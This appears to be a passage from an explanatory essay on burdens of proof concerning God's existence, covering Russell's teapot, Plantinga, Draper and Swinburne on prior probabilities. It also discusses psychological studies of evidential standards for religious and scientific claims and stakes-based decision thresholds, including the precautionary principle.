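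A lack of evidence doesn't always oblige people to deny a claim, as with the coin under the cup, so Scriven needs a further premise. He could say that God would probably have left evidence, so finding none would count against God's existence, as Eva and Hartmann describe. Or he could say that God's existence was very improbable to begin with. Either premise works for Santa Claus, since parents know who bought the presents. Theists reject both premises about God, so Scriven has to argue for whichever one he uses.

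Scriven also held that defective proofs of God are worthless however many there are. This is correct if each proof relies on something that is equally probable with or without God. But weak pieces of independent evidence can add up, like the correct guesses in the card experiment, so Scriven has to show that the proofs have no force at all, not just that none is conclusive. His better objection is that one proof may concern a first cause and another a source of morality, and they support each other only if there is some reason to think that these are the same being.

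### Russell's teapot

In a 1952 essay, Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to see. Nobody could disprove it, but if he added that nobody should therefore doubt it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. Doubters would seem eccentric only if ancient books described the teapot as real and children learned about it every Sunday.

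Russell was answering people who talk as if sceptics had to disprove religious doctrines. His argument against them is roughly this:

1. Nobody can show that the teapot isn't there.
2. It is still reasonable not to believe in the teapot.
3. So the fact that nobody can disprove a claim doesn't oblige anyone to believe it.
4. So theists can't support belief in God just by pointing out that nobody has disproved it.

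In 1958 he used the teapot for a stronger conclusion, saying that he thought the Christian God "just as unlikely". Many atheists have followed him, and their argument needs different premises:

1. There is no evidence for or against the teapot.
2. It is nevertheless reasonable to believe that there is no teapot.
3. There is no evidence for or against God.
4. We should treat two claims alike if neither has any evidence for or against it.
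5. So it is reasonable to believe that there is no God.

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga rejects the first of these premises. He says we have plenty of evidence against the teapot. As far as we know, a teapot could get into orbit around the Sun only if a country with a space programme launched it. Plantinga argues that no such country would waste its money like that, and that if one had, we would have heard about it on the news. An American company has since launched a sports car into orbit around the Sun, which shows that people will spend money on such things, but the launch was reported in the news, as his argument predicts.

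A defender of the teapot argument could change the story so that aliens left the teapot there a million years ago. We would then not expect a news report about it, but most people would still feel sure that there was no teapot, because the claim is so specific. Hardly any of the things that might be drifting between the Earth and Mars are teapots. So the new teapot is improbable before anyone looks, and the comparison works only if God is improbable beforehand too.

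Peter van Inwagen, a Christian philosopher, thinks the teapot is good rhetoric but far from convincing once someone spells out its logic. University of Notre Dame's *The evidentialist objection to belief in God*, a handout on his work, explains his difficulty with such arguments. They claim that belief in God has a certain defect, and that we should deny the existence of anything with that defect. If the defect is only that there is no reason to believe in the thing, the coin shows that the rule is wrong. The rule is much better if the thing must also be highly improbable, but then the atheist has to show that God is highly improbable. Van Inwagen even says that no thesis is irrational to accept merely because one lacks a compelling argument for it. The teapot isn't a counterexample, because someone who believed in it would also be ignoring good reasons against it.

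Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, finds a different fault in the comparison. People who disagree about the teapot can agree about everything else in the world, but theists and atheists can't. Theists think the universe is the way it is because of God, so an atheist has to hold that something else explains it or that nothing does. In a book-length debate, Pearce argues that God explains why there is something rather than nothing, while Oppy argues that there are only natural causes.

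Garvey is right that atheists take on a commitment that people who deny the teapot don't. But a claim that would explain a great deal can still be false. After the discovery of Neptune, some astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, which would have explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit but doesn't exist.

Russell's original point still holds. If a claim is impossible to disprove, people will fail to disprove it whether it is true or false. Their failure has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no reason to believe in the teapot or in God.

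### Can belief in God be rational without an argument?

According to the University of Colorado's *Are Proofs of the Existence of God Religiously Relevant?*, Scriven thought faith was well founded only if there was evidence for what people had faith in. Plantinga disagrees. He calls a belief properly basic if it is rational to hold it without inferring it from anything else, the way people believe they had breakfast this morning. He thinks belief in God can be properly basic.

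In a 1983 essay, Alvin Plantinga examined a traditional rule that would prevent belief in God from being basic, meaning rationally held without support from other beliefs. The rule allows a belief to be basic only if it is self-evident, evident to the senses, or about something the believer can't be wrong about, such as being in pain. It would also exclude ordinary memories, such as having eaten breakfast. Plantinga objected that the rule fails its own test. It isn't self-evident or evident to the senses, people can be wrong about it, and nobody has derived it from beliefs that pass.

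Plantinga later proposed that God has given people a sense of the divine, which produces belief in God directly, much as memory produces beliefs about the past. If God exists, he would probably want people to know him, and a belief from this sense would come from a faculty working as it should. If there is no God, the belief probably has some less reliable source. Chan and Standefer (2025), in *Should atheists be worried about modal Calvinist epistemology?*, use the term "de jure objections" for arguments that belief in God is irrational whether or not he exists. If Plantinga is right, a critic can't easily make such an argument, and must first show that God probably doesn't exist.

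Plantinga raised the best-known objection himself. In the comic strip *Peanuts*, Linus believes that the Great Pumpkin rises out of the pumpkin patch every Halloween. If belief in God needs no argument, why should belief in the Great Pumpkin need one? Plantinga replied that someone who rejects one rule about basic beliefs doesn't have to accept every belief as basic, just as people can recognise a nonsense sentence without having a definition of meaning. He thinks we should work out a better rule from clear examples, and that Christians may include belief in God among theirs. He also thinks the two beliefs differ in a relevant way, because God has given people a tendency to believe in him, while the Great Pumpkin doesn't exist and so can't have given anyone such a tendency.

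Critics answer that any community could say this. Linus and his friends could take belief in the Great Pumpkin as one of their clear examples and say that the Great Pumpkin had given them a sense of its presence. Plantinga can reply that they would be wrong, since there is no Great Pumpkin. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't help an outsider decide which community to believe. Plantinga has at most shown that theists can reasonably believe in God without an argument, and they would still need one to convince anybody else.

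The theologian John Hick had made a similar objection to Flew. He wrote that a religious man no more infers God's existence than the rest of us infer the existence of the world we see. Flew agreed that a person can reasonably hold a false belief. A general whose reliable scouts have reported tanks in a town should believe them, even if the tanks have since left. Flew also agreed that seeing something for oneself is better than inferring it. But critics doubt that religious experience is a way of seeing anything, and Flew thought a believer who didn't try to answer them was no longer being rational.

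Draper offers some grounds for the doubt. Everyone has a memory that works nearly all the time, whereas the supposed sense of the divine works at most now and then, and many people never have an experience that seems to be of God. People who do have such experiences almost always believed in God already or had a lot of contact with a theistic religion.

McAllister, in *Evidence is Required for Religious Beliefs*, thinks Plantinga's opponents are right to demand evidence but have too narrow an idea of what it is. Leaving aside any practical benefits of belief, he compares believing to betting on a race between two horses. Someone who knows nothing about either horse, and wants to avoid losing money as much as to win it, shouldn't bet. Similarly, a person who wants only the truth shouldn't believe something without some overall indication that it is true.

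If something seems true to a person, McAllister counts that as evidence for it. In one example, Al is camping by a lake in Michigan and looks up at the stars. It strikes him vividly that somebody must have made all this, and he comes to believe in God. Al has no argument, but McAllister says he has the same kind of evidence that everyone relies on. People can see that a friend is upset without being able to list the signs. Even a chemist who tests for acid depends in the end on the litmus paper looking red.

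On this account, if something seems true to a person, that creates a presumption in its favour that stronger reasons can defeat. McAllister accepts that most believers will eventually meet such reasons and have to deal with them. He also quotes Plantinga conceding in 1993 that if seeming true is evidence, then beliefs in a well-ordered mind are always based on evidence. So McAllister and Plantinga disagree mainly about what to call evidence.

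McAllister's standard has the advantage of being the same for every belief, but it doesn't show how strongly Al's experience counts as evidence. That depends on how often people would have such experiences under a starry sky if there were no God. The lights in the sky may likewise have looked like spacecraft to the believing friend. This gives him some evidence, but what we know about how easily lights deceive people outweighs it. Al can also only report his experience to others, who must then weigh it as testimony.

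### How probable is God before the evidence?

Several of these disputes have depended on the prior probability that God exists. The Christian philosopher Richard Swinburne thinks that theism's simplicity raises its prior probability. In *The Existence of God* (2004) he argues that infinitely many theories fit any set of data, so scientists have to choose among them by preferring the simpler ones. Theism is the theory that there is one person with no limits on his power, knowledge or freedom. If God's power had a limit, we would want to know why it had that particular one, but this question doesn't arise if he has no limits. Similarly, Swinburne says, physicists would rather suppose that a particle has no mass than that it has some odd fraction of a unit, if both fit the data.

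Draper argues that theism starts with a very low probability. He compares source physicalism, the view that the physical world came first and produced minds, with source idealism, the view that something mental came first and produced the physical world. They mirror each other, so he considers them equally probable before looking at the evidence. Theism in its usual form is one very specific kind of source idealism, in which a single all-powerful, all-knowing, eternal and morally perfect mind came first.

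Draper puts no numbers on this, but suppose that each of those five details had an even chance of being true, given source idealism and the details before it. Theism would then be 1/2^5, or 1/32, as probable as source idealism, and so 1/32 as probable as source physicalism. Unless the evidence favoured theism over source physicalism, theism's probability could be at most 1/33, or about 3%.

Swinburne would say that this counts one idea several times. A person without limits would know everything and, he argues, would also do what is best, because someone who knows what is best and has no contrary desires will do it. If the only separate details were a single mind and its lack of limits, theism would be only four times less probable than source physicalism, and the maximum would rise to 20%. Draper replies that knowing what is good doesn't make anybody want to do it, which seems true of people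 at least. It is hard to say whether it would be true of God, or whether simplicity is a good guide to the origin of everything. We can check that simple theories have done well in physics, but we can't check whether they do well at explaining the origins of universes, because we have only one to observe.

The low prior would matter less if the evidence strongly favoured God. Draper thinks theists overstate this evidence by citing general facts and leaving out more specific ones. For example, consciousness is more probable if there is a God, but we also know that conscious minds depend heavily on brains, which is more probable if the physical world came first. If each fact favoured its side by ten to one, the two would cancel out.

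Draper also has an argument that avoids the dispute about simplicity. He compares God with a playwright, a creator just like God except that he cares more about a good story than about anyone's welfare. Draper thinks the playwright's prior probability is at least as high as God's, whatever that is, and that we should expect a playwright's world to mix good and evil as ours does. If that mixture were a hundred times more probable given the playwright than given God, and no other evidence distinguished them, God's probability would be at most about 1%. Theists can answer that God has good reasons for allowing evil, but they would have to make those reasons plausible enough to lower that ratio.

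Two people can disagree about this and still both reason correctly from their starting points. Suppose Ruth finds Swinburne persuasive and gives God a 50% chance of existing before considering the evidence, while Ben prefers Draper's reasoning and gives God a 1% chance. Suppose also that they agree completely about how strongly the evidence favours God's existence.

| Likelihood ratio they agree on | Ruth ends at | Ben ends at |
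|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 2,000 | 99.95% | 95% |

With a ratio of 20, Ruth and Ben both multiply their odds by 20, but Ruth ends up nearly sure that there is a God and Ben still thinks there probably isn't. Neither has miscalculated, and telling one of them that they have the burden of proof wouldn't bring them closer to agreement. They could look for much stronger evidence or argue about their priors. If the evidence is evenly balanced, Ruth should stay undecided, and Ben should still think that God almost certainly doesn't exist.

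### When does an agnostic need an argument?

The biologist T. H. Huxley invented the word "agnostic" for people who, like him, admitted they were ignorant about matters on which theologians were confident. People now use "agnosticism" both for being undecided about whether God exists and for the claim that nobody knows, or could reasonably believe, either answer.

Being undecided about God's existence needs little defence. The philosopher Anthony Kenny says he is an agnostic because he can find flaws in every argument he knows for or against it. Draper points out that even if this justifies Kenny in suspending judgment, it may not justify him in thinking that no intelligent, well-informed person has a justified belief about God. An agnostic who makes that claim about everyone has to argue for it.

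Robin Le Poidevin has offered such an argument, for the modest conclusion that nobody knows:

1. There is no firm basis for judging that either theism or atheism is more probable before the evidence.
2. There is no firm basis for judging that the total evidence favours either of them.
3. So there is no firm basis for judging that either is more probable.
4. So nobody knows whether theism is true.

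He uses "theism" broadly, to mean that the universe has an ultimate cause that acted intentionally and is the source of love and moral knowledge. He supports the first premise by saying that less specific claims are more probable, and that nobody can show whether theism in this sense is more or less specific than its denial. One defence of the second premise is that atheism, like other denials, covers many theories. To find out how well atheism fits the evidence overall, someone would have to average how well each of these theories fits it, weighted by their prior probabilities, and nobody has done so.

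Draper replies that the third step doesn't follow. Suppose we knew that theism was at most ten times as probable beforehand as one particular atheistic theory, and that the evidence was a thousand times as probable under that theory. The theory would then be at least a hundred times as probable as theism, so the probability of theism would be at most 1%. We would know this without working out any average. Theists probably can't use the same shortcut, because even if theism were much more probable than one atheistic theory, another could still be true.

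Few people who are undecided about God are also undecided about Zeus, so even an agnostic who speaks only for himself may have to explain the difference. He may think that a cause of the universe is a less specific idea than a thunder god on Mount Olympus, or that it would explain more. These are decent reasons, but theists and atheists can both dispute them. An agnostic who relies on the evidence being evenly balanced also needs a prior near the middle, so he has to answer Draper's case for a low prior.

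An agnostic could also consider God's existence improbable without believing that God doesn't exist. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket will almost certainly lose. If a high enough probability justified belief, someone could reasonably believe of each ticket that it would lose, while also believing that one would win. Draper thinks this inconsistency is probably harmless, since sensible people hold many beliefs and also believe that some of them must be wrong. Others, including the atheist Graham Oppy, find it unacceptable. An agnostic who agreed with Oppy could put the chance that God exists at 1% and still decline to say that he doesn't.

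## Do people judge religious and scientific claims by the same standard?

Ruth and Ben start from different priors for God, so they can weigh every piece of evidence alike and still disagree. Believers and nonbelievers might also differ because they unfairly ask for more evidence when they dislike a claim. Psychologists have looked for unequal demands by asking people how many cures it would take to convince them that a prayer or a medicine works.

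### How many cures would it take?

*Religious People Endorse Different Standards of Evidence* (McPhetres and Zuckerman, 2017) reports three studies with a total of 702 participants. In the first, participants read about a group that was trying to cure the sick with either a new medicine or prayer. The group had tried its method on one person, who recovered. Participants then said how many more people would have to recover before they could be certain the method was responsible. The other studies asked similar questions about predicting coin tosses and identifying the guilty suspect in a crime.

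Lobato (2024) reports in *The Role of Prejudice in Understanding Epistemically Unwarranted Beliefs* that religious participants asked for fewer repetitions when the method was prayer than when it was medicine, while nonreligious participants asked for about the same number for both. Religious participants also asked for fewer repetitions than nonreligious participants did for prayer, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on medicine.

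Lobato, Tabatabaeian and colleagues (2019), in *Religiosity Predicts Evidentiary Standards*, repeated the medicine and prayer study after publicly registering their plans. They aimed for twice as many people in each group, in case the original had overestimated the effect, and ended up with 703. This time, only some participants said how many more recoveries would make them certain that the method worked, while the others said how many people would have to stay ill before they were certain that it didn't. Everyone answered on a twelve-step scale from one to "100+".

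| Participants | Successes needed to accept the claim | Failures needed to reject the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | fewer for prayer than for medicine | about the same for both |
| Nonreligious | about the same for both | fewer for prayer than for medicine |

Each group therefore treated prayer and medicine alike in one direction but not the other. Lobato added in an interview in Dolan (2019), *Religious people show a general tendency towards credulity compared to nonreligious people*, that the religious participants were generally quicker to accept claims and slower to reject them, even when the claims were about medicine. He warned against concluding that either group had better standards, because checking everything would make daily life very slow and believing everything can be dangerous.

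### Unequal demands without a double standard

Two people can hold a claim to the same standard and still need different amounts of evidence, because they start with different odds. Suppose a believer and a nonbeliever will each accept that prayer works only once they are 95% sure, which means odds of 19 to 1. They agree that each recovery is twice as likely if prayer works. The believer starts at even odds and needs five recoveries, since 2^5 is 32. The nonbeliever starts at 1 to 1,000 and needs 15, three times as many, since 2^15 is 32,768.

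People's starting beliefs also affect how many failures they need to see before rejecting a claim. If each failure halves the odds and both people reject a claim once it falls below 5%, the believer needs five failures, while the nonbeliever was below 5% before anyone prayed. Neither the religious participants' readiness to accept prayer nor the nonreligious participants' readiness to reject it is enough to show bias.

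However, different priors don't neatly explain the whole pattern. If nonreligious participants rejected prayer sooner because they thought it less likely to work than medicine, they should also have asked for more recoveries before accepting it. If religious participants accepted prayer sooner because they thought it more likely to work, they should also have been slower to reject it. The study found neither difference, but it may have missed them, for example because someone who wanted 200 recoveries and someone who wanted 2,000 both had to answer "100+". People may also have meant different things by "certain".

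Researchers can remove the influence of prior beliefs by using a task on which nobody has an opinion beforehand. In the usual version of the beads task, two jars each hold mostly beads of a different colour, and participants see beads drawn from one jar until they are ready to say which jar it is. *Believers in pseudoscience present lower evidential criteria* reports that people with more pseudoscientific beliefs stopped sooner on this task and on another neutral one. They may need less evidence in general, or they may be impatient. But needing little evidence for every claim is not a double standard. These participants were also sorted by belief in pseudoscience and the paranormal, not by religion.

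### What people count as a reason

People could also apply different standards by accepting different kinds of reasons. *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science* (Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo, 2023) reports three studies with 707 participants, all from the twelve US states with the highest proportions of evangelical Christians. In the first study, one group rated 19 possible reasons for accepting a claim, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), once for science and once for religion.

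In the second study, 118 people each considered one religious and one scientific belief that they agreed with about equally, such as "Prayer works" and "The Moon causes tides". They ticked their own reasons for holding each belief. The table gives the average score for religion minus the average score for science.

| Kind of reason | Example | Rating of the reason (1 to 4) | Share of such reasons ticked |
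|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | It's in Scripture | +0.64 | +40 points |
| Ethical | Believing it encourages people to be good | +0.58 | +17 points |
| Intuitive | My heart tells me it's true | +0.48 | +47 points |
| Affiliation | The people I love believe it | +0.18 | +2 points (not significant) |
| Explanatory | It makes sense | −0.07 (not significant) | +8 points (not significant) |
| Scientific | There is good scientific evidence for it | −0.44 | −60 points |

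Participants still gave evidence and explanation as their main reasons for belief in both domains. But they said their religious beliefs mattered more to them and were less open to revision.

Metz and colleagues matched the beliefs so that a difference in confidence couldn't explain the results. The matching may have been imperfect in the second study, since the text reports no significant difference in confidence but a table shows one. In the third study, of 218 people, they found no such difference and got the same results for scientific, religious and intuitive reasons, but not for ethical ones.

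Some of these differences could be reasonable. A theist who thinks God gave people a sense of the divine has grounds to trust their heart about God but not about the tides. The ethical reasons are harder to defend. The fact that a belief encourages people to be good is not evidence that it is true, unless there is some reason to expect true beliefs on the subject to have good effects. Someone who accepts this reason for believing in God but would reject it for a belief about the tides seems to be using two standards, or to want something other than truth from one of the beliefs.

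The position people take on a subject also matters. In the third study, 41 people chose a belief that contradicts the scientific consensus on a disputed topic, such as that vaccines can cause autism. They relied more on religious reasons than people who agreed with the consensus, and were about 1.1 points less open to revising their belief on a seven-point scale. People who chose a belief such as "There is no God" were about 0.8 points more open to revising it than people who chose a religious belief, and their belief mattered less to them.

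### The same nonsense from a scientist and a guru

In *The Einstein effect*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries impressive-sounding but meaningless statements, randomly credited to a scientist or a spiritual guru. Because the statements were meaningless, neither source offered better evidence than the other. Participants rated each statement's credibility on a seven-point scale.

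On average, people rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points higher than the guru's, and they rated it higher in every country, although the researchers had expected no overall difference between the two sources. The gap shrank by about 0.21 points for each standard deviation increase in religiousness, so a person one standard deviation more religious than average would still favour the scientist by about half a point. Religious people gave the guru more credit than nonreligious people did, but even very religious people tended to find the scientist more credible.

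This counts against the idea that religious people simply trust spiritual authorities over scientific ones. But the spiritual authority in the study was a guru, and a devout Catholic may have no more reason than an atheist to trust one. Hoogeveen and colleagues chose a guru so that the source wouldn't belong to any one religion. That made the countries easier to compare, but it made the study a weaker test of how people treat their own religious leaders.

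A later experiment, *The effect of source credibility on the evaluation of statements* (2022), used recordings of ambiguous claims about the cosmos, such as "cosmic entities absorb energy at all frequencies". Again, people found the scientist more credible than the other speaker. Those with strong supernatural beliefs tended to believe both speakers, while those with a strong belief in science favoured the scientist by a wider margin.

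Trusting one source more than another isn't a double standard either. If scientists are right about the cosmos more often than gurus, the same statement has a higher likelihood ratio when a scientist makes it. Hoogeveen and colleagues note that two people who trust different sources can rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions after hearing the same statement. Participants in their experiment were mistaken to find the statements credible at all, and they did so more often when the source was the scientist.

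### Is religious belief a different attitude?

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks many of these comparisons treat two different attitudes as the same. In 2014 he proposed that people usually hold religious claims as "credences", which work more like imagining than like believing a fact. A factual belief guides what people do and infer in every setting, and they tend to drop it when the evidence goes against it, whereas a religious credence guides them mainly in religious settings and is affected much less by contrary evidence.

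Alabama Public Radio's *Are Factual And Religious Belief The Same?* contrasts two examples. Many people believed that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, and stopped believing it when very little happened. Doomsday cults have often kept their beliefs after the world failed to end on the date they predicted. In Madagascar, Vezo people endorsed some ideas about life after death when researchers asked in a ritual context, but not in a naturalistic one. Metz and colleagues cite work showing that English speakers tend to say they "believe" that God exists but "think" that aspirin isn't a cure, which fits the proposal that religious and factual belief differ.

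If Van Leeuwen is right, asking whether religious people have a lower standard of evidence is a bit like asking whether children who pretend that Play-Doh is a cookie have a lower standard of evidence for thinking so. This might protect believers from the charge of bias, but Van Leeuwen says that someone who holds a creed in this way may have no right to press it on others as though it were a factual belief.

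One objection is that people stake their lives on religious claims. Some refuse medicine and rely on faith healing, which is hard to explain unless they really think it will work. Hong, Zhang and Wang (2025) make this point in *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers*. To test how far religious beliefs respond to evidence, they asked believers in China and online to predict, on a scale from −3 to +3, how answered and unanswered prayers would change a person's belief.

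In the Chinese study, 44 Christians predicted that a devout Christian's belief would fall by 0.67 on average if he prayed for his father's safe flight and the plane crashed, and by 0.39 if he prayed to get into a particular school and failed. They expected successful prayers to change belief more than failed ones. Participants in the online studies also expected belief to rise more after an unlikely success, which makes sense if they treat success as evidence that prayer works. If prayer always worked, recovery from a cancer that kills 90% of patients would have a likelihood ratio of 10, compared with about 1.7 for a cancer that kills 40%.

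These results suggest that religious beliefs respond to evidence more than we would expect from Van Leeuwen's account, though participants were predicting changes in belief, not undergoing them. The Muslims in the Chinese study fit his account better, because they predicted that belief would rise after both answered and unanswered prayers. As with the bear tracks in the snow, the two opposite results can't both make the claim more probable. A doctrine that God tests people through hardship could explain why an unanswered prayer doesn't lower the probability that God exists, but not why both results should raise it. The participants may have meant that hardship makes people more devoted, which they could be without thinking God's existence more probable.

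### Can I believe it, or must I?

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they dislike. They can usually accept a claim they like, because almost any claim has some evidence in its favour, and reject one they dislike, because almost any evidence has some flaw.

In *Motivated Skepticism*, Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave students a fake medical test. The students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to check for an enzyme deficiency that supposedly led to disease. The strip never changed colour. The researchers had told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Students who got bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

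Most students had good reason to think they were healthy, so the bad news was also more surprising, which may explain what looks like a double standard. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) largely avoided this problem by giving people a logic puzzle that required choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. People did better when the rule implied that they themselves would die young. The same cards could refute the rule however probable someone thinks it is, so a low prior doesn't easily explain why people looked harder for them when they wanted the rule to be false.

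A similar approach could settle whether people have a double standard for religion. Researchers could first ask people how likely they think it is that a method works, and how often they think patients would recover with and without it. They could then ask how many recoveries would convince each person, and calculate how sure that person would be on accepting the claim. Suppose a believer gives prayer and a new medicine a 50% chance each, and thinks that each recovery doubles the odds in both cases. If the believer needs two recoveries to accept prayer but seven to accept the medicine, they accept prayer at 80% and the medicine only at 99%. That would be a double standard, unless the believer had another reason for caution, such as the medicine's side effects. A nonbeliever would also have a double standard if they rejected prayer at 20% but the medicine only at 1%.

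Researchers could also ask people to agree on a test of prayer before they see the result. If believers wanted to repeat the test only when prayer failed, and nonbelievers only when it succeeded, that would be some evidence of bias in both groups. The evidence would be stronger if the difference remained among people who had thought success and failure equally likely.

No study seems to compare people's standards for religious claims with their standards for predictions about technology. The experiments on prayer and medicine concern effects that people could observe within weeks. Lobato told Dolan that people may set very different standards for predictions about the far future, whether scientific or religious, and gave Armageddon and the long-term effects of climate change as examples. Until someone makes that comparison, any claim that people accept weaker evidence for superintelligence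 than for a religion, or the reverse, is a guess.

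## Do high stakes change how much proof is needed?

The believer who accepted prayer at 80% but wanted to be 99% sure of the medicine could defend the difference by pointing out that even a useless medicine can have harmful side effects, so a mistake about it is worse. Pigliucci and Boudry call a burden of proof evidential if it depends only on how probable the claim is, and prudential if it also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction. One of their examples is the safety of food additives. For a chemist who only wants the truth, wrongly calling an additive harmful is as bad as wrongly calling it harmless. For a health ministry, approving a harmful additive is worse because it could make thousands of people ill, while banning a harmless one might only make some sweets less colourful.

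### When is it worth acting?

Someone deciding whether to guard against a harm can make two mistakes. A false positive is acting when there is no harm, and a false negative is failing to act when the harm is real. Let c be the cost of acting needlessly, and let b be the net loss that acting avoids when the harm is real. If p is the probability that the harm is real, then acting gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, compared with doing nothing. On average, acting is worthwhile if

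p × b > (1 − p) × c.

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (c + b) > c, so the rule is to act when

p > c / (c + b).

Suppose a smoke alarm goes off at night. If there is no fire, leaving the house is 1 unit worse for the family than staying in bed. If there is a fire, staying in bed is 10,000 units worse than leaving. Leaving is therefore the better choice when the probability of a fire is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. If only one alarm in 200 means a real fire, the probability is 0.5%, about 50 times that threshold. The family should leave, even though the alarm is almost certainly false.

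In a criminal trial, the action is to convict, c is the harm done by convicting an innocent person, and b is the harm avoided by convicting a guilty one. According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means c is ten times b, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If c were a hundred times b, it would be about 99%. The jury needs to be much surer than the family because a needless conviction does far more harm than a needless trip to the garden.

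The stakes determine how high the odds of a claim must be before we act on it, but only evidence can raise those odds. The rule is to act when the odds of harm exceed c/b, where c is the loss from acting needlessly and b is the benefit of acting when the danger is real. A family that thought there was one chance in a thousand of a fire should leave without waiting to learn more. A jury whose suspect is one of 1,000 people who could have committed the crime would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to reach the 91% threshold, or odds of 10 to 1. Pigliucci and Boudry warn against looking only at the stakes. However terrible cancer is, people should ask how plausible it is that such low-energy radiation causes it before they give up their mobile phones.

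### A ladder that is probably safe

People can be right to act as if a claim were false while believing that it is true. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster adapt Dare and Kingsbury's story about a borrowed ladder. A man comes to clean his brother's gutters, but only his brother's ladder is long enough. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that it would give way, and that a fall would be 100 times as bad as leaving the gutters dirty. He should stay on the ground if the chance of a fall is greater than 1/101, or about 1%, so he shouldn't climb, even though he is 95% sure that the ladder is safe.

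Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster point out that a man who refuses to climb a ladder doesn't thereby commit himself to calling it unsafe. In another version of the example, an insurer forbids him to climb unless the ladder passes a particular test. If it failed, he could still reasonably believe that it was safe, but he shouldn't climb it. They contrast him with a man who is late for an appointment and comes to a fork in the road. Going left by mistake would be as bad for him as going right by mistake, so he should take whichever road is more likely to be correct.

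Some philosophers go further and hold that the stakes change what a person knows, a view called pragmatic encroachment. On this view, the man might know that the ladder is safe when he wants it to hold a flowerpot, but not when he wants to climb to the roof. Their best evidence is that it sounds absurd to say "I know this ladder is safe, but I won't climb it." A simpler explanation is that telling people you know a ladder is safe suggests you are sure enough to use it, and he isn't. The view also implies that he could gain knowledge by deciding to leave the gutters alone, without learning anything about the ladder. The threshold explains why he should stay on the ground without implying that his knowledge depends on his plans, because his probability is 95% whatever he plans to do.

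### Must scientists weigh the costs?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists must weigh the consequences of error themselves because accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of their job. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they didn't insist on being surer.

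Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered that scientists should give probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. Suppose tests leave one chance in 10,000 that a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus. A doctor vaccinating a child might refuse any risk above one in a million, while a vet vaccinating a pet monkey might accept one in a thousand. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is safe, the doctor will use a vaccine he should refuse, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet will refuse a vaccine he should use. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each can decide according to the risk he is willing to accept.

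Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of one in 10,000 has accepted a hypothesis about that probability. Jeffrey said that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't look much like ordinary science, since physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

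Jeffrey is right that one verdict can't suit everyone who will use it. But a laboratory has to stop testing and report a number, and how much checking is worthwhile depends on what people will use the number for. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgments in practice. For example, a panel that must label each risk "likely" or "unlikely" has to decide which way to err in borderline cases.

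### The precautionary principle

Pigliucci and Boudry describe the precautionary principle as an application of the prudential burden. In January 1998, 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators agreed on a well-known version of it at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Their version calls for precautions when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The participants complained that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had harmed them.

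The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts a weaker version, like the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement: a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls this kind of claim a useful truism, since nearly a fifth of Americans in one poll opposed any costly step on global warming until people were sure it was a problem. The threshold also supports the weak version, because waiting for certainty makes sense only if acting needlessly would be infinitely worse than failing to act.

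Sunstein criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that, taken seriously, it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. Strict testing of new drugs protects people from dangerous ones, but some patients die while waiting for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. In 2001 the US government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost more than $200 million a year and might save anywhere from five lives a year to more than a hundred. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said the cost of removing arsenic had already closed some water companies, whose customers then dug wells with even worse water. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give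 guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

The best reply comes from Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. One common defence applies the principle only to risks supported by a certain amount of evidence. Steel objects that a precaution's side effects may have that much evidence too. He instead adds two requirements. First, any use of the principle must specify a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a precaution, and the same rule must not also count against that precaution. Second, people should prefer the least costly precaution that passes this test.

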